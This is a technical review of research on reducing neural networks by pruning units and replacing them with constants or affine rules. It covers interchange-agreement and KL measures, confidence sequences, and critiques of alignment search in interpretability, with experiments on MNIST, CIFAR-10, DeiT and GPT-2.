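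These tests would take very little computing time. The swaps are in the last hidden layer, so Asiaee stores the activations once and reruns only the final step of the network. A full set of 2,000 swaps takes less than 8 milliseconds on average, and fitting the affine rules takes about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. Both effects may contribute. If so, removing the gradient term would reduce the extra KL, and holding the replacements fixed would remove much of the rest.

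## What happened on larger image networks

The MNIST network is small, and Asiaee replaced units only in its last hidden layer. The revised paper adds tests on a network for colour photographs and an image transformer. Affine replacement did badly on both before retraining, and on the photograph network it lost even its advantage in class agreement.

### Lower agreement than random removal

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Asiaee used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and reduced the layer of 256 units just before the logits. A crude baseline removes units at random and replaces them with their means. The table gives interchange agreement without retraining.

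| Units kept | Affine replacement | Random removal with means |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.388 | 0.723 |
| 50% | 0.282 | 0.538 |
| 25% | 0.217 | 0.378 |

Affine replacement did much worse at every size than random removal, a baseline that any sensible method should beat. With three quarters of the units kept, the affine network disagreed with the original on 61 percent of swaps, compared with 28 percent for random removal. The gap narrows as fewer units remain, probably because both scores approach the level expected by chance for two unrelated classifiers.

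Constants did much better than affine functions. When Asiaee chose units by the gradient-and-curvature score and replaced them with the best constants, agreement was 0.584 with half of the units kept. That is twice the affine figure but only 0.046 above random removal, so the choice of replacement seems to have mattered far more than the choice of units.

There was a hint of this on MNIST, where affine replacement fell behind variance-based removal as the share of retained units grew. On CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the units retained, affine replacement did worse than even random removal.

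The problem may lie in the swaps. With 128 units kept, Asiaee measured 86.4 percent accuracy for affine replacement with 500 calibration images and 87.2 percent with 10,000. These figures probably come from the same kind of network, since 128 is half of the CIFAR-10 layer. If so, the affine network classified ordinary photographs well and went wrong when the swaps mixed two of them, as one would expect from replacements that depend on swapped parents.

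### Random parents did as well as correlated ones

Asiaee also tested whether choosing the parents more carefully would help. On the CIFAR-10 network with half of the units kept, agreement was 0.264 when the parents were the retained units most correlated with the removed one, 0.265 when they were chosen by a correlation rule that also considers outgoing weights, and 0.266 when they were chosen at random. Random parents also gave the lowest KL divergence.

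This is surprising if an affine rule is meant to reconstruct the removed unit from the units most similar to it. Asiaee concludes that affine replacement mainly supplies extra adjustable weights.

The difference in KL may be due to collinearity, meaning strong correlation among the parents, though the test did not measure it. Randomly chosen parents are less alike, so they are less likely to receive the large opposing weights that fail during swaps. They also predict the removed unit less well, so their weights may be smaller and the replacement closer to a constant, which would also lower KL. Comparing the sizes of the fitted weights would help distinguish these explanations.

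Neither account explains the low agreement. Random parents raised it by at most 0.002, but they should have raised it noticeably if collinear parents were the main cause. Whatever keeps agreement near 0.26 affects all three rules. The gradient term may be responsible, because it can push hundreds of separately fitted replacements in the same direction regardless of which parents they use.

### Units fitted one at a time

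Fitting units separately does not account for how their errors can add up or cancel. In the quadratic estimate of the loss, these interactions appear as cross-curvatures, which measure how changing one unit alters the slope of the loss with respect to another.

The first version of the paper assumed that such interactions were weak and left a systematic check to future work. The revision includes a measurement. Asiaee drew 50 random blocks of 32 units from the CIFAR-10 layer in each of three training runs, computed the curvature matrix H of each block, and calculated

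‖H − diag(H)‖ / ‖H‖,

where diag(H) keeps only the diagonal entries and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is 0 if the units don't interact. The average was 0.849, which means that about 72 percent of the sum of squares lies off the diagonal. A block has 992 off-diagonal entries and only 32 diagonal ones, so a typical interaction is still smaller than a typical unit's own curvature, by a factor of about 3.5. But there are so many interactions that their total can easily outweigh the terms that the scores include.

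Removing units in stages is a partial remedy. Once the first unit has changed by δ₁, the gradient for a second unit becomes approximately g₂ + H₁₂δ₁, where g₂ is its original gradient and H₁₂ is the cross-curvature. Recalculating the scores and constants after that change accounts for the first error. Asiaee reduced the layer from 256 units to 192, recalculated, and then reduced it to 128. Compared with removing all 128 at once, this raised agreement from 0.584 to 0.614 and lowered KL from 0.710 to 0.597.

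The improvement is modest, which is unsurprising because each stage still removes 64 units as if they were independent. Smaller stages might do better but would require more computation. The experiment used constants, so it doesn't show how much of the affine network's poor agreement comes from fitting the affine rules separately. Measuring that would require fitting those rules jointly or in stages.

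### DeiT-Tiny before and after fine-tuning

The largest test used DeiT-Tiny, an image transformer with about 5.7 million parameters, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Affine replacement left it with an accuracy of 2.6 to 4.4 percent, barely above the 1 percent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled images, brought both this network and networks whose units Asiaee had removed at random close to the baseline of 84.62 percent or slightly above it.

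The recovery is weak evidence about the replacements, because folding makes them only a starting point for training. Reduced networks that keep the same units have the same layers and number of weights, whether the engineer used constants or affine rules. In the earlier example, affine replacement turned a neuron into 1.1p + 0.4, while mean replacement turned it into 0.5p + 1. Further training can change either pair of numbers into the other. Networks that keep different units don't share this equivalence, but training can also change the retained units so that they compute what the removed ones supplied.

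Retraining can hide how badly pruning damaged a model. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a language model whose perplexity on web text rose to 24,686 after pruning removed half of it by narrowing its layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24,686 equally likely tokens. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models pruned to the same size by other methods.

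Even a limited repair can have this effect. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compared simple magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, with two more elaborate criteria, Wanda and SparseGPT. The gaps between the three were large when the researchers left the pruned models alone. When the researchers adjusted the remaining weights in each part of the model to reproduce that part's original output, the gaps shrank and, in larger models, disappeared.

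This is good news for compression, since an engineer who plans to fine-tune may not need a sophisticated replacement. But it makes accuracy after fine-tuning a poor test of fidelity, because training on labels rewards correct answers and does not train the reduced network to respond to internal swaps as the original did. As with the retrained classifiers of Hooker and colleagues, the fine-tuned network is no longer the one under study.

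### Affine rules that preserve accuracy

The collapse of DeiT-Tiny does not mean that affine replacement fails on transformers in general. Zhang and Yang removed half of the hidden units in the neuron blocks of five DeiT models and replaced them with affine functions of all the retained units, without fine-tuning. They tested on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task. The last two columns of the table show the accuracy when they also removed half of the attention dimensions, with rules fitted on 100 or 4,000 images.

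| Model | Intact | Half of hidden units removed | Both halved, 100 images | Both halved, 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.0% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| DeiT-Small | 79.7% | 69.4% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| DeiT-Base | 81.7% | 72.2% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| DeiT-Large | 84.6% | 82.1% | 78.9% | 80.3% |
| DeiT-Huge | 85.0% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

Removing half of the hidden units lowered DeiT-Tiny's accuracy by 17 percentage points and DeiT-Huge's by less than 1. The smallest model lost the most, presumably because it has the least redundancy, but it still kept over three quarters of its accuracy.

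In a separate comparison on DeiT-Base with half of the hidden units removed, Zhang and Yang reached 72.0 percent accuracy, compared with 68.6 percent for the method of Tang and colleagues and 66.4 percent for variance-based pruning with mean replacement. These methods can keep different units, so the differences in accuracy don't isolate the effect of the replacement. The benefit of affine compensation is clearer at higher compression. With 70 percent of both kinds of structure removed from DeiT-Huge, it raised accuracy from 43.8 to 75.4 percent.

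Tang and colleagues found a similar benefit on CIFAR-10. They removed 65 percent of the channels in ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, which reduced its accuracy to 17.6 percent. Ridge regression from the retained channels raised accuracy to 84.8 percent without fine-tuning.

Several differences in the fit could explain why these methods preserved accuracy on deep networks while Asiaee's did not on DeiT-Tiny. The methods of Zhang and Yang and of Tang and colleagues use every retained unit as a parent, and they fit the removed unit's own activation instead of a target shifted by the gradient of the loss. They also consider only the effect on the input to the next layer. The quadratic estimate of the loss has to account for every later layer, and Asiaee's bound on its error grows quickly with the number of those layers. The bound contains the cube of the product of the later layers'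 maximum amplifications, so three further layers that can each double a signal multiply it by (2 × 2 × 2)³ = 512. Although the bound applies to ReLU networks and is probably pessimistic, it suggests that a method that works just before the logits may work much less well in the early blocks of a transformer.

However, neither of the successful methods has been tested with interchanges. The affine network for CIFAR-10 may also have had good accuracy on ordinary photographs, yet at half size it agreed with the original on fewer than 30% of swaps. Using every retained unit as a parent could make a rule more fragile under swaps, since extra parents raised KL on MNIST.

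The repair can also fail on ordinary inputs. Tang and colleagues applied their method to LLaMA-2-7B, a language model, after pruning it with Wanda. With half of each layer removed, the repair cut perplexity on web text from 132 to 26. With 70 percent removed, it raised perplexity from 509 to 2,127. At that level of pruning, a better linear reconstruction of each block no longer guarantees better final predictions.

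### How much calibration data the rules need

The results give only limited support to the idea that affine rules fail for lack of data, although an affine rule has more numbers to fit than a constant. When Asiaee used twenty times as many calibration images, accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Tang and colleagues found that the benefit rose quickly with the first few samples and had levelled off by 128 images for ResNet-18 and 128 text sequences for LLaMA-2-7B.

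Sensitivity to the amount of calibration data did not decline steadily with model size, although Zhang and Yang report that larger models need less of it. DeiT-Base gained 8.9 points from using 4,000 images instead of 100, far more than either of the smaller models. DeiT-Small gained only 1.1 points, and DeiT-Large and DeiT-Huge also varied little.

The choice of calibration images can matter as well as their number. Asiaee calibrated constant replacements on images from only five of the ten classes and tested them with swaps between images from all ten. With 500 calibration images, KL was 0.472 when the units were chosen by the weight-aware score (variance times squared outgoing weights) and 0.616 when they were chosen by variance alone. With 2,000 images, KL was 0.480 and 0.599. Quadrupling the number of images barely changed KL, as one would expect if the missing classes were the problem.

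The best evidence for affine rules comes from Zhang and Yang's measurements on DeiT-Large. On images not used for fitting, their rules recovered 47 percent of what pruning had removed from the neuron blocks and 78 percent of what it had removed from attention. Rules fitted directly on those test images would have recovered less than one percentage point more, even when the calibration and test images came from different classes. The correlations the rules rely on therefore hold across ordinary photographs of quite different things. Unlike a change of subject, interchange interventions break these correlations, so fitting the rules on more photographs would not necessarily help.

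### Networks that differ only in scale

The clearest result in the revised paper is about which units a method keeps. Rescaling a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights, as described earlier, changes the unit's activation but not the network's output, so a method that looks for the network's mechanisms should keep the same units before and after rescaling.

To test this, Asiaee rescaled every unit in the layer by its own random factor and ran the selection again. Overlap is the number of units kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. Two random halves of a layer share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so the overlap expected by chance is one third. In the revised version, variance scoring had an overlap of 0.346, so its two selections were almost unrelated. The weight-aware score kept exactly the same units both times.

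The first version of the paper shows how this affects fidelity. The table covers the MNIST network with 256 of 512 units kept, the removed units replaced by means or other constants, and scaling factors between 0.1 and 10.

| How units were chosen | Overlap | IIA after rescaling | KL after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-aware score | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.582 |
| Gradient and curvature | 1.000 | 0.735 | 0.833 |
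| Variance | 0.451 | 0.617 | 1.502 |
| Random | 0.340 | 0.554 | 1.852 |

Before the rescaling, variance scoring did almost as well as the weight-aware score, with an IIA of 0.776 and a KL of about 0.61. Afterwards it was closer to random selection, although the rescaling had not changed the original network's behaviour. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) identifies the same weakness in magnitude pruning. It proposes scoring weights by the paths that run through them from input to output, because the two scaling factors cancel along any path through a rescaled unit.

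This is a strong argument against treating variance as a measure of a unit's role, but a weaker one against using variance in practice. Ordinary training doesn't multiply units by random factors of up to 10, and the two scores were nearly tied on the network as trained. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* reports that DeiT-Base kept over 70 percent of its original performance immediately after pruning by variance. DeiT also uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, and the rescaling is not exact for that function.

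Affine replacement has a scaling problem of its own. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so rescaling units doesn't change which parents are chosen, but it does change the effect of the ridge penalty. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 turned the rule r = 1 + 2p into 1 + 1.67p. If the engineer first multiplies p by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the same penalty gives 0.55 + 2.26p in the original units. The parent now needs a weight only a tenth as large, so the penalty hardly affects that weight and shrinks the intercept instead. Multiplying the removed unit by 10 has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times stronger.

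Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different affine reductions, even if they keep the same units and use the same parents. Tang and colleagues' proportional penalty corrects for a scaling factor shared by all the retained units, but not for factors that differ between units. Dividing every activation by its standard deviation before the fit would remove this dependence on scale.

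### A less favourable verdict in the revision

The first version of the paper, posted in February 2026, presented affine replacement as a way to improve fidelity at a fixed network size. It reported the rise in KL and called the method a "controllable fidelity tradeoff" that would not always be the better choice. Asiaee expected the largest gains when swaps were frequent and few units were kept.

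The revision keeps the MNIST results but gives them less weight. It describes the benefit as extra capacity whose value depends on the measure, and says that constants chosen by the weight-aware score beat affine replacement on CIFAR-10. The abstract now emphasises the rescaling test. These changes are a fair reading of the new evidence, since affine replacement should have done well in a case like the CIFAR-10 network with a quarter of its units kept.

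It is still unclear why the two networks gave opposite results for class agreement. The CIFAR-10 network has a narrower final layer and learned a harder task. The comparisons also differed, since Asiaee compared affine rules with constants at the same size on MNIST, while the CIFAR-10 figures come from a wider comparison of methods. The fitting procedure may also have changed. Asiaee describes the parent-selection test on CIFAR-10 as using a "corrected" regression, but the MNIST differences in the revision match those in the first version to four decimal places. If "corrected" refers to a change in the code, the MNIST gain comes from the older fit, and repeating the MNIST experiment with the newer fit would show whether the gain holds.

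## What a high agreement score does and does not show

On MNIST, affine replacement raised class agreement but also raised KL divergence, which should be low, so neither score can be used in place of the other. Both scores depend on the logits, and a small enough error in the logits guarantees a good result on both. But the logit error can be large even when both scores are good.

### From logit error to agreement

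In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee proves a bound that connects logit error to class agreement. Apply the same interchange intervention to the original and reduced networks. The margin is the original's highest logit minus its second highest. The squared logit error is the sum, over all classes, of the squared differences between the two networks' logits. If D is the average squared logit error and the margin is at least g in every run, then

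agreement ≥ 1 − 4D/g².

The proof takes three steps.

1. Suppose the networks choose different classes in some run. The original's top class leads every other class by at least g, but in the reduced network it no longer leads the class that network chose.
2. For that lead to disappear, the top class's logit must fall by at least g/2 or the other class's must rise by at least g/2. The squared logit error in that run is therefore at least g²/4.
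3. If more than 4D/g² of the runs disagreed, those runs alone would push the average error above D.

With g = 4 and D = 0.4, every disagreement requires a squared error of at least 4, so at least 90 percent of runs must agree.

The bound can be tightened. Closing a gap of g requires a total squared change of at least g²/2 across the two logits, which occurs when each moves by g/2. Counting both changes replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2 and raises the guarantee in the example to 95 percent.

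Real networks rarely have a minimum margin, so Asiaee gives another version of the guarantee that treats every run with a small margin as a possible disagreement. If 3 percent of runs have a margin of 4 or less and D is again 0.4, the guaranteed agreement falls from 90 percent to 87 percent. This loss is unavoidable because even a tiny error can change the top class when two classes are nearly tied.

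The bound has limited use for measuring agreement, because D has to come from runs with swaps, and the same runs can be used to count how often the classes match. The bound is more useful as a reason to choose units and replacements by their effect on the logits. The weight-aware score does this, but it estimates D well only if the removed units vary on the calibration data as they do in the tests and if their errors do not interact. On CIFAR-10, the errors interacted strongly.

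### Why agreement does not limit logit error

A small logit error also limits KL divergence, because of a standard property of softmax. The divergence equals half the variance of the differences between the two networks' logits, weighted by the softmax probabilities at some point between the two sets of logits. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range is at most twice the squared logit error. Average KL is therefore at most D/4, or 0.1 nats when D is 0.4.

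High agreement does not limit the logit error or the KL divergence. Suppose the original network always produces logits of 2 and 0, and the reduced network produces 20 and 0. They choose the same class in every run, but the squared logit error is 324. The original gives the second class a probability of 12 percent and the reduced network gives it about two in a billion, so the KL divergence is 2.0 nats.

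D also counts shifts shared by all the logits, which do not affect the probabilities. KL does not count them, so it is a better measure than D to report alongside class agreement.

### Fidelity as an average over stated tests

An agreement score also depends on which tests the experimenter runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) defines fidelity as the average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For each test, the experimenter draws one input and one intervention and assigns a score between 0 and 1. For class agreement, the score is 1 if the two networks output the same class and 0 otherwise. The experimenter runs a few thousand tests to estimate the average.

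Scores at swap rates of 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore averages over different tests, which is why the affine MNIST network with 64 units could score 92.9 percent at 0.1 and 46.2 percent at 0.5. For the same reason, a report should give the swap rate with each score.

### Confidence intervals and early stopping

Any estimate from a sample has some uncertainty. When the experimenter fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

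estimate ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the interval extends 3.0 percentage points on each side.

This calculation is invalid if the experimenter watches the results and stops when they look good. Suppose a reduced network agrees with the original on half of all tests. An experimenter who commits to three tests has a 1/2 chance of finding agreement on a majority of them. One who stops as soon as a majority agree has a 5/8 chance of finding a majority within three tests and an 11/16 chance within five, and with no limit will eventually find one. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. Each has only a small chance of missing the true value, but an experimenter who keeps checking will eventually reach one that misses it.

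A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95 percent probability, all contain the true value, so the experimenter can stop at any point. Asiaee's simplest version divides the 5 percent chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth test a share proportional to 1/n². This makes the interval wider. After 2,000 tests, it extends 7.0 points on each side instead of 3.0.

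A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. To test whether the true agreement is 0.9, the experimenter starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each agreement and by 0.55 after each disagreement. If 0.9 is right, the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the experimenter can reject 0.9. With no disagreements, that happens after 62 tests. Asiaee's method adjusts the stakes as results arrive. It needed 64 tests to establish at least 90 percent agreement for an unreduced network, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding version.

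To test the method under frequent monitoring, Asiaee looked at the results after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95 percent betting interval contained the true value in 96.6 percent of 500 repetitions.

### Results on MNIST and GPT-2

Several of the reduced MNIST networks reached 90 percent agreement at a swap rate of 0.1, but none did at 0.5. The table gives the number of tests needed to establish 90 percent agreement, with a limit of 10,000.

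| Method | Units kept | Estimated agreement | Tests, Hoeffding | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 64 | 92.9% | not reached | 1,813 |
| Affine | 128 | 95.6% | 3,393 | 131 |
| Affine | 256 | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Variance-based | 128 | 91.7% | not reached | 4,725 |
| Variance-based | 256 | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Random | 256 | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The choice of confidence interval can also determine whether a difference is distinguishable from zero. With 256 units kept and a swap rate of 0.5, affine replacement disagreed with the original 3.3 points less often than random removal did. The Hoeffding interval for this difference extends 6.7 points on each side and includes zero, but the betting interval extends only 1.6 points on each side and excludes it.

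When Asiaee set the removed units to zero, the networks agreed with the original only about 10 percent of the time at the lower swap rate, as expected from guessing among ten digits. This was true whether they kept 32 units or 384, although removing fewer units should do less damage, and random removal reached 98.8 percent with 384 units kept. The zero condition may have been faulty, so this result is weak evidence against replacing units with zeros.

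Asiaee also tried concentrating tests on likely failures, while giving over-sampled interventions less weight so that the average still referred to the original distribution. This did not reduce the typical number of tests. Ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests to show that one affine network's agreement was below 70 percent, while a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. Showing that a different network's agreement exceeded 90 percent took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with the other sampler.

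The GPT-2 experiment measures the effect of components rather than the fidelity of a reduced model. Asiaee ran GPT-2 Small on corrupted IOI prompts, restored selected heads to their values on the clean prompts, and measured how much of the lost logit difference returned. For five circuits of 3 to 13 heads, average recovery ranged from 95.9 to 97.2 percent. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals extended about 0.5 percentage points on each side. For the 13-head circuit, 102 tests were enough to establish 90 percent recovery, and 357 were enough to establish 95 percent.

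The smallest circuit, with three name movers, recovered 96.4 percent, but this does not mean that three heads can perform the task. A name mover's output on the clean prompt already contains the name that earlier heads helped to select, so copying that output into the corrupted run also copies the answer. The recovery figure is precise, as its narrow interval shows, but it is not evidence that the circuit is complete.

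The score also caps each prompt's recovery at 100 percent. This prevents prompts that overshoot from cancelling out prompts that fall short, a problem in earlier IOI scores, but it hides the overshoot. Asiaee acknowledges that even when a confidence interval establishes the value of a score, the score may not capture the right mechanism.

### High agreement from untrained networks

Asiaee's reduced networks retain units from the original network, so it is obvious which units correspond. Researchers often want to compare a network with an algorithm written in words, and must then decide which activations represent the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search learns this correspondence. It applies a reversible function to a layer's activations, swaps some of the transformed values between inputs, and then reverses the transformation. Training adjusts the function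 until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. In this setting, IIA measures agreement between the network and the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the function can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can achieve perfect IIA with almost any network that solves the same task. The proof also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs, that each layer has activations capable of producing every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. A sufficiently flexible function can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, it can convert the new combination into activations that produce the required output, so the experimenter attributes to the network a computation that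 the function performs.

The experiments show that training can find such functions even for networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested classifiers whose weights were still random on one task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors are either both equal or both unequal. They reached over 80 percent IIA using a small reversible neural network as the function.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With the flexible function, IIA was 100 percent for randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its IIA was nearly perfect throughout training. With a linear function, IIA rose as the model got better at the task.

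This is strong evidence that a high IIA alone does not prove a mechanism. Testing on inputs that differ substantially from the training inputs is a partial safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test prompts, the learned function failed to generalise and IIA was low. The perfect scores therefore depended partly on memorising how particular names appear in the activations.

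### Restricting or fixing the map

One response is to allow only linear functions. This seems reasonable for language models, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do represent variables this way, so the restriction could miss real mechanisms in other networks.

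Linear functions can also produce misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a function can join two unrelated directions. Suppose activation a is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. Activation b controls the verb. Negative values give "is", positive values give "are", and b is −1 for both subjects. The function outputs two coordinates, a and b − a, and for "man" the second is 0. If an experimenter replaces the first coordinate in a "man" sentence with its value from a "woman" sentence and keeps the second, b becomes 0 + 1 = 1. The network then answers "are", as if gender determined whether the verb is singular or plural.

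A more plausible example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy. The proposed variable recorded whether to carry a one, so replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation followed by a linear function of two coordinates could control the tens digit in this way. But removing those two directions lowered accuracy only to 98.8 percent, and a similar function could use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10. Self-repair could explain the small drop in accuracy but not the ability to add arbitrary amounts, so Llama probably doesn't use this feature to carry.

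In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee fixes the correspondence in advance by matching each retained unit to itself, so there is no learned function between the networks that could supply the answer. This is a good reply to the result with random networks, provided that the experimenter also fits the replacements without using the test swaps. Fitting flexible replacements directly to IIA would bring back much of the problem.

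Fixing the correspondence doesn't show that the retained units have a meaning. Asiaee trained a small network on a Boolean formula, the XOR of "x₁ and x₂" with "x₃ or x₄", and kept 32 of the 64 units in its last hidden layer. The reduced network had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.927 when the weight-aware score was used to choose the units, compared with 0.794 when they were chosen at random. The test compares the reduced network only with the original, so it doesn't establish that any unit computes "x₁ and x₂", although Asiaee presents the result as recovery of the formula's structure.

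Even a network with random weights can agree closely with its own reduced version, and any network agrees perfectly with a copy that keeps all its units. Scores for untrained networks would help readers judge how much agreement comes from the shared units and weights alone. Asiaee included an untrained image network as a control, but the plots pool its scores with those of two trained networks.

A low score is ambiguous too. If the original network spreads a variable across many neurons, swapping individual neurons may change only part of that variable. Low agreement would then reflect the choice of units as much as the quality of the replacement.

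### What an experimenter should report

Someone repeating an ablation or reduction experiment needs more than its headline score. Asiaee's checklist lists the inputs, the interventions, the score and a confidence sequence, along with any adaptive sampling or correction for multiple comparisons. Reports of experiments with replacement values need further details.

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
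| Replacement rule | The constant or formula, the number of parents, the ridge penalty, and whether fitting used correct labels |
| Reference data | The inputs used for averages, resampling or fitting, how many there were, and how they differ from the test inputs |
| Interventions | Which units the experimenter could swap, the swap rate, how base and source inputs were paired, and what removed units did during a swap |
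| Class agreement | The number of tests, the rule for stopping, an interval, and the score for randomly chosen units |
| KL divergence | Which distribution comes first, the baseline run, any cap, and the spread across tests |

Agreement and KL should come from the same tests, at several swap rates including zero.

Multiple comparisons matter when researchers scan a model for important parts. If an experimenter tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and reports the best, an ordinary 95 percent interval for that head is too narrow. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent error rate by 144, which leaves about 0.035 percent for each head.

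The test inputs should also match the intended use. Asiaee warns that people could mistake a reduced model for evidence of safety when the tests covered too narrow a range of situations. More tests from the same range would narrow the confidence interval without fixing that problem.
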